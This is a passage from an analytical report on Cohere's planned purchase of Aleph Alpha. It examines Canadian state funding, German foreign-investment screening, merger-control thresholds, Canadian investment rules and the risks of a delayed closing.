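Lucy Hargreaves of the advocacy group Build Canada, whom Soltys quotes, objects that the federal government will own and fund companies that it also buys from and regulates. A government that owns 4.5% of Cohere has a reason to give it contracts, and those contracts would raise the ARR that investors use to justify the price. At a multiple of 41 times ARR, a federal contract worth $10 million a year would add about $410 million to the company's value, and the government's stake would gain about $18 million on paper. Rivals bidding for the same work would have reason to worry. Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of the BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, thinks the Cohere deal undermines the case for strategic government investment.

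Champagne answers that other countries support their AI companies too and that scale matters in such industries. That is a fair reason for some kind of support. It is less clear why Canada should provide that support by buying shares at this price, when the government could have funded the jobs and data centres with a loan or a grant and left the valuation to private investors.

### Two governments and two headquarters

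The Canadian conditions are compatible with Cohere's plan for headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. Cohere has to keep its "Canadian headquarters", which doesn't rule out another one elsewhere. It also has to "maintain" its Canadian incorporation, which means the parent is already a Canadian company and will remain one, governed by federal or provincial company law. Managers and a large part of the business can still be based in Berlin.

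Neither the Canadian nor the German government wants an American company to buy Cohere and move its research to California, and an owner that wanted to sell might have to satisfy both. But their interests differ over where Cohere grows. Germany has secured its own promises about jobs, research and investment, and Schwarz Group hopes that Cohere will rent computing capacity from its cloud. Cohere can put a research team in Toronto or Heidelberg, and money it spends on a Canadian data centre isn't available to spend in Germany.

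With $5 billion to spend, Cohere can probably keep both its Canadian and its German promises. If money ran short before 2030, the Canadian promises would be harder to break because they come with numbers, dates and possibly unpaid instalments. The published version of Germany's guarantees has no job target or deadline.

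## Approvals and closing

By early December 2026, neither Cohere nor Aleph Alpha had announced that the deal had closed, and no regulatory filing or clearance had been reported. The approval most likely to matter is Germany's foreign investment screening, in which the government checks whether a foreign purchase of a German company threatens security or public order. Merger control, which protects competition, probably doesn't apply to the purchase because the two companies' sales are too small, though Schwarz Group's investment in Cohere could need its own filing. Both conclusions are inferences from the law and the known facts.

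### The conditions and the shareholder vote

In April, Schwarz Digits said the deal needed approval from shareholders and the "competent authorities", but did not specify which company's shareholders or which authorities. An article from the IT magazine CIO, reposted by longform.social (2026), reports, citing a footnote, that only Aleph Alpha's shareholders had to agree. The Decoder also mentions only Aleph Alpha's shareholders. This is normal for a purchase, because Aleph Alpha's owners are giving up their shares, while Cohere's board can usually issue new shares without its shareholders' approval, unless large investors have negotiated a right to object.

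In September, Cohere mentioned only "final regulatory approvals". The word "final" could mean that some authorities had already agreed, or just that approval was the last step. Riehl reported that the companies expected to close the merger later in 2026.

Neither company has published the result of a shareholder vote. There may not have been a separate one, because the owners of a GmbH sell their shares in a contract before a notary, and every owner who signs has agreed to the sale.

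The companies have also not disclosed a cancellation fee or a final deadline. Contracts of this kind usually contain a long-stop date, after which either side can withdraw if the conditions have not been met. For example, the Taiwanese company GlobalWafers agreed to buy the German wafer maker Siltronic for more than €4 billion, but the German government had not finished its review when the deadline passed at the end of January 2022. The purchase lapsed even though the government had not prohibited it, and GlobalWafers owed Siltronic €50 million.

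If the Cohere deal is a share purchase, a notary will have to file a new list of Aleph Alpha's shareholders with the commercial register once it closes. Anyone can read that list, so the closing will be publicly visible.

### When German investment screening applies

Germany's rules for reviewing foreign investment are in the Foreign Trade and Payments Act and an ordinance issued under it, according to the law firm Dechert's guide, *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Germany has tightened the rules several times. A presentation by the German law firm POELLATH, *fonds aktuell modul 3*, lists a lower review threshold in 2018 and an extension to advanced technologies in April 2021.

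The general review covers buyers from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Canada belongs to neither, and its trade agreement with the EU doesn't exempt its companies. Cohere couldn't avoid the review by buying through a European subsidiary, because the rules also cover indirect purchases.

The size of the stake matters next. The thresholds, measured in voting rights, depend on what the German company does:

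| Activity of the German company | Threshold | Filing |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, software made for it, large cloud services | 10% | Mandatory |
| Listed advanced technologies, including some AI | 20% | Mandatory |
| Anything else | 25% | Voluntary, but the ministry can start a review |

Cohere is buying all of Aleph Alpha, so the deal passes every ownership threshold. A filing would be mandatory if Aleph Alpha's products are on the list, but it is unclear whether they are.

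The ordinance doesn't list all AI. It covers products that use AI to solve specific problems, can optimise their own algorithms, and are usable for at least one of four purposes:

- automated cyberattacks
- imitating people to spread targeted disinformation
- analysing speech or identifying people remotely by biometrics, for surveillance suited to internal repression
- analysing data on people's movements, locations or communications for the same kind of surveillance

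A language model can easily imitate a person in writing, so Aleph Alpha's models plausibly meet the second description. It is less clear that they can optimise their own algorithms. A finished model normally stays fixed until its developer retrains it. But training does optimise the model automatically, and a cautious lawyer would not rely on the distinction. The wording dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and fits today's models poorly.

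Cohere has good reason to file even if the list doesn't cover Aleph Alpha. Without a filing, the economy ministry, which runs the screening, can open a review up to five years after the signing. A buyer that applies voluntarily can get a certificate of non-objection, which removes that risk.

When a filing is mandatory, the share transfer has no legal effect until the ministry clears it. Until then, the buyer may not direct the target's business or receive certain security-sensitive information from it. Deliberate violations are punishable by up to five years in prison.

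### Government and military customers

Germany has a second, stricter review for defence companies. It applies to any foreign buyer, including one from the EU, that acquires a stake of at least 10%. It covers companies that make or develop military goods on Germany's export control list, and makers of certain security products for handling classified government information.

Aleph Alpha's framework contract with BWI, the armed forces' IT provider, doesn't by itself put the company in this category, because the category depends mainly on the product. Document-drafting software is an ordinary office tool even when a soldier uses it. If Aleph Alpha had specially developed or modified software for military use, the stricter review would probably apply. Mukherjee and Pasquini name defence among the sectors the combined company wants to serve, but that isn't evidence that Aleph Alpha already makes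 such software.

Aleph Alpha's public-sector work also matters in the general review, where the ministry asks whether the purchase is likely to impair public order or security in Germany or another EU country. It would want to know who can see confidential files, who controls software updates, and whether government ministries could keep using the software if Cohere withdrew support.

The ministry can also consider whether a foreign government controls the buyer. Canada's planned stake in Cohere, at most about 4.5%, is far too small to give it control on its own, but any special rights attached to the stake could give the ministry more to examine.

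### The timetable and possible outcomes

The ministry has two months from learning of the signed contract to decide whether to open a formal review. If it opens one, it has four months from receiving complete documents to finish. It can add three months in difficult cases and one more if the purchase particularly affects defence interests.

The table assumes that the ministry learned of the contract on the day of signing, took all the time it was allowed, and received complete documents in mid-November.

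| Stage | Time allowed | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on whether to open a formal review | 2 months | mid-November 2026 |
| Formal review | 4 months | mid-March 2027 |
| Extension for a difficult case | 3 months | mid-June 2027 |
| Extension for defence interests | 1 month | mid-July 2027 |

These dates can slip because the review period pauses while the ministry waits for further information or negotiates conditions with the companies. Dechert warns that some complex reviews run well past the statutory deadlines. However, the companies may have started informal talks with the ministry before signing, which would make a fast decision easier.

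The lack of news by early December has several possible explanations. If Cohere filed immediately and the ministry didn't open a formal review, clearance came automatically in mid-November, and nobody had to announce it. Cohere could also have filed late, or the ministry could still be conducting a formal review. The ministry doesn't publish a running list of its cases, but members of parliament sometimes ask about them formally. Deutscher Bundestag's *Prüfung der geplanten Übernahme der CECONOMY AG durch einen chinesischen Konzern* (2026) is the government's reply to one such question, about the Chinese company JD.com's bid for the owner of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn.

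A review can end with clearance, clearance with conditions, or a prohibition. Dechert notes that prohibitions have become more common in recent years, but that the ministry has been willing to negotiate remedies in sensitive cases. The companies can accept conditions in a contract with the government, or the ministry can impose them by order.

Germany seems unlikely to prohibit the deal. Canada is a NATO ally, and Germany's best-known prohibitions involved Chinese buyers. The federal cabinet would have to consent to a prohibition in the general review, and its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, publicly supports the deal. But the economy ministry runs the review, and neither Wildberger's support nor the government's planned one-euro stake in Cohere amounts to legal clearance. The negotiated safeguards may resolve some of the questions a review would raise, if the ministry accepts them.

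New investment screening rules will probably come too late to affect the merger. Dechert expected a first draft of a separate German Investment Screening Act in summer 2026. According to Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026), a legal publisher's guide, the revised EU screening regulation is expected to apply from late 2027.

### Merger control

Competition authorities review mergers when the companies' turnover, or sometimes the price, exceeds fixed thresholds. Turnover means actual sales in the last completed financial year, so Cohere's ARR is only a rough guide. Aleph Alpha's turnover was €41.5 million in 2025. Cohere's was very roughly $120 million, or about €105 million, for a combined total of around €150 million. Counting all $240 million of Cohere's year-end ARR as revenue raises the combined total to €250 million.

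The European Commission reviews a merger if the companies have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. There is an alternative test for companies active in many member states, with four requirements:

- combined worldwide turnover above €2.5 billion
- more than €100 million each in the EU for at least two companies
- combined turnover above €100 million in each of at least three member states
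- more than €25 million each for at least two companies in each of those three states

Both tests exclude deals in which every company makes more than two thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. Cohere and Aleph Alpha are far below both worldwide turnover thresholds.

Germany's thresholds are lower, and since 2017 it has also had a test based on the purchase price. Legislators introduced it because large companies were buying start-ups with valuable technology but hardly any sales.

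| | German turnover test | German transaction-value test | Cohere and Aleph Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined worldwide turnover | Above €500 million | Above €500 million | About €150–250 million |
| Largest German turnover of any party | Above €50 million | Above €50 million | Probably below €50 million |
| German turnover of another party | Above €17.5 million | No other party above €17.5 million | Aleph Alpha is probably above €17.5 million |
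| Price | Irrelevant | Above €400 million | About €1.7 billion |
| Target's business in Germany | Covered by the turnover thresholds | Substantial | Substantial |

The companies' combined turnover is too low for either German test, although the implied price of about $2 billion is more than four times the threshold in the transaction-value test. Aleph Alpha's German sales are also too high for that test, which is meant for targets with little turnover. If domestic customers still provide 90 to 95% of its revenue, as they did in 2024, its German turnover is €37–39 million.

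中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the signing, gives Aleph Alpha's 2023 revenue as less than €1 million. This outdated figure can be misleading because it makes Aleph Alpha look like the kind of target the value test was made for, although the combined turnover would still be too low.

The conclusion also holds under a higher estimate of Cohere's revenue. osna.fm's *Aleph Alpha Joins Cohere to Challenge US Tech Giants* reports that the 90/10 ownership split is intended to reflect the companies' revenues. The known figures contradict this, but if it were true, Cohere's revenue would be nine times Aleph Alpha's and the total would be €415 million, still below €500 million. If the merger closes in 2027, the relevant year would probably be 2026. At the recent pace of growth, Cohere would have about €310 million in revenue that year and Aleph Alpha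 perhaps €55 million, which together is also below €500 million.

### Could Schwarz Group change the result?

Schwarz Group's turnover probably doesn't count toward the €500 million and €50 million thresholds for the purchase of Aleph Alpha, though its annual sales of more than €170 billion would satisfy both. The parties are the buyer and the target, and a selling shareholder's turnover is normally excluded. The group's turnover would count on the buyer's side if it controlled Cohere, but a stake of around 4% is far from control unless the group has extraordinary rights.

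Schwarz Group's investment in Cohere is a separate transaction, and German merger control can apply to small stakes. A purchase below 25% needs a filing if it gives the buyer "competitively significant influence" and the parties meet the thresholds. This would be unusual at 4%, but a board seat, vetoes and a close supply relationship would strengthen the case, and Schwarz Group could have all of these as lead investor and cloud host. Its stake could also grow later if part of its structured financing is convertible debt.

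If the investment gave the group such influence, the thresholds would be easy to meet. Once it owns Aleph Alpha, Cohere has German turnover above €17.5 million, so the turnover test applies. Before then, Cohere's German sales may be below that, but Schwarz Group's €500 million commitment exceeds the value test's €400 million threshold. That test would also require Cohere to have substantial operations in Germany.

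Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has one month for an initial review and five months in total if it opens a full one. The group sells cloud services through STACKIT and Cohere sells AI models, so the main competition question would be whether rival model suppliers keep fair access to STACKIT. This concern is unlikely to block the investment because STACKIT competes with much larger cloud companies.

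The EU also screens acquisitions for foreign subsidies, which could be relevant because Canada is funding Cohere. A filing is mandatory only if the European company being bought has at least €500 million of turnover in the EU, about twelve times Aleph Alpha's total. The Commission can ask for a filing in smaller cases, but there are no reports that it has done so here.

### Canadian rules for Cohere's new owners

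The share exchange and the Series E also bring foreign investors into a Canadian company. The Investment Canada Act requires a filing when a foreigner acquires control of a Canadian business, and the government must decide whether large purchases are of "net benefit" to Canada. Buying less than a third of a corporation's voting shares normally doesn't count as acquiring control. Aleph Alpha's owners would together hold about 10% of Cohere, and Schwarz Group about 4%, so neither stake should trigger these requirements.

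Under the Act's national security rules, the government can review a minority investment of any size, and its guidelines list AI among the sensitive technologies. If an investor voluntarily notifies the government, officials generally have 45 days to begin the review process; otherwise they have five years. Once regulations define the sectors, amendments from 2024 will also require investors to file before making some minority investments that give them both access to important technical information and rights such as a board seat.

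Investors tied to foreign governments get closer scrutiny. Among Cohere's shareholders, this applies most clearly to Prosperity7, because the Saudi state controls its owner, Aramco. It could also apply to Germany's planned one-euro stake, which would give a foreign government special rights in a Canadian AI company. Canada has encouraged the partnership, so it probably knows of and accepts those rights. But its own investment in Cohere doesn't replace a security review of other shareholders.

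### If closing slips or an authority sets conditions

A short delay would do little damage because Aleph Alpha has enough cash to wait and can keep selling its own products. But Cohere can't merge the research teams or install Ilhan Scheer and Samuel Weinbach in their new posts until the deal closes, and employees and customers would have to wait longer to learn which products will be kept.

The long-stop date, which has not been disclosed, makes a long delay riskier. If Aleph Alpha's owners get a fixed number of Cohere shares, a fall in Cohere's valuation would give them a reason to withdraw from the deal after that date, and a fall in Aleph Alpha's sales would give Cohere a reason to do so.

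A failed deal would also change the ownership of Cohere after the Series E. In the earlier hypothetical example, Cohere has 100 million shares at $205 each, including 10 million promised to Aleph Alpha's owners. New investors get 24.4 million shares for $5 billion, or 19.6% of the company. If the deal fails, Cohere never issues the 10 million shares, so the new investors own 21.3% and the post-money valuation falls from $25.5 billion to about $23.4 billion. The new investors are no worse off if Aleph Alpha was worth $2 billion, and better off if it was worth less.

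Conditions from the German government could include keeping sensitive data and source code in Germany, limiting foreign staff's access to some contracts, or placing defence work in a separate subsidiary. Most of these would reduce the savings Cohere expects from the merger. An order to sell part of Aleph Alpha would cost more. If that part were worth $200 million, then under a fixed 90/10 ownership split before the new funding, Aleph Alpha's owners would bear only $20 million of the loss and Cohere's shareholders would bear the other $180 million.

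Cohere therefore had good reason to seek a right to withdraw or renegotiate the price if the authorities' conditions were too severe. The sellers would have wanted Cohere to be obliged to accept any conditions the authorities set. The companies haven't disclosed which of these terms, if either, the agreement includes.
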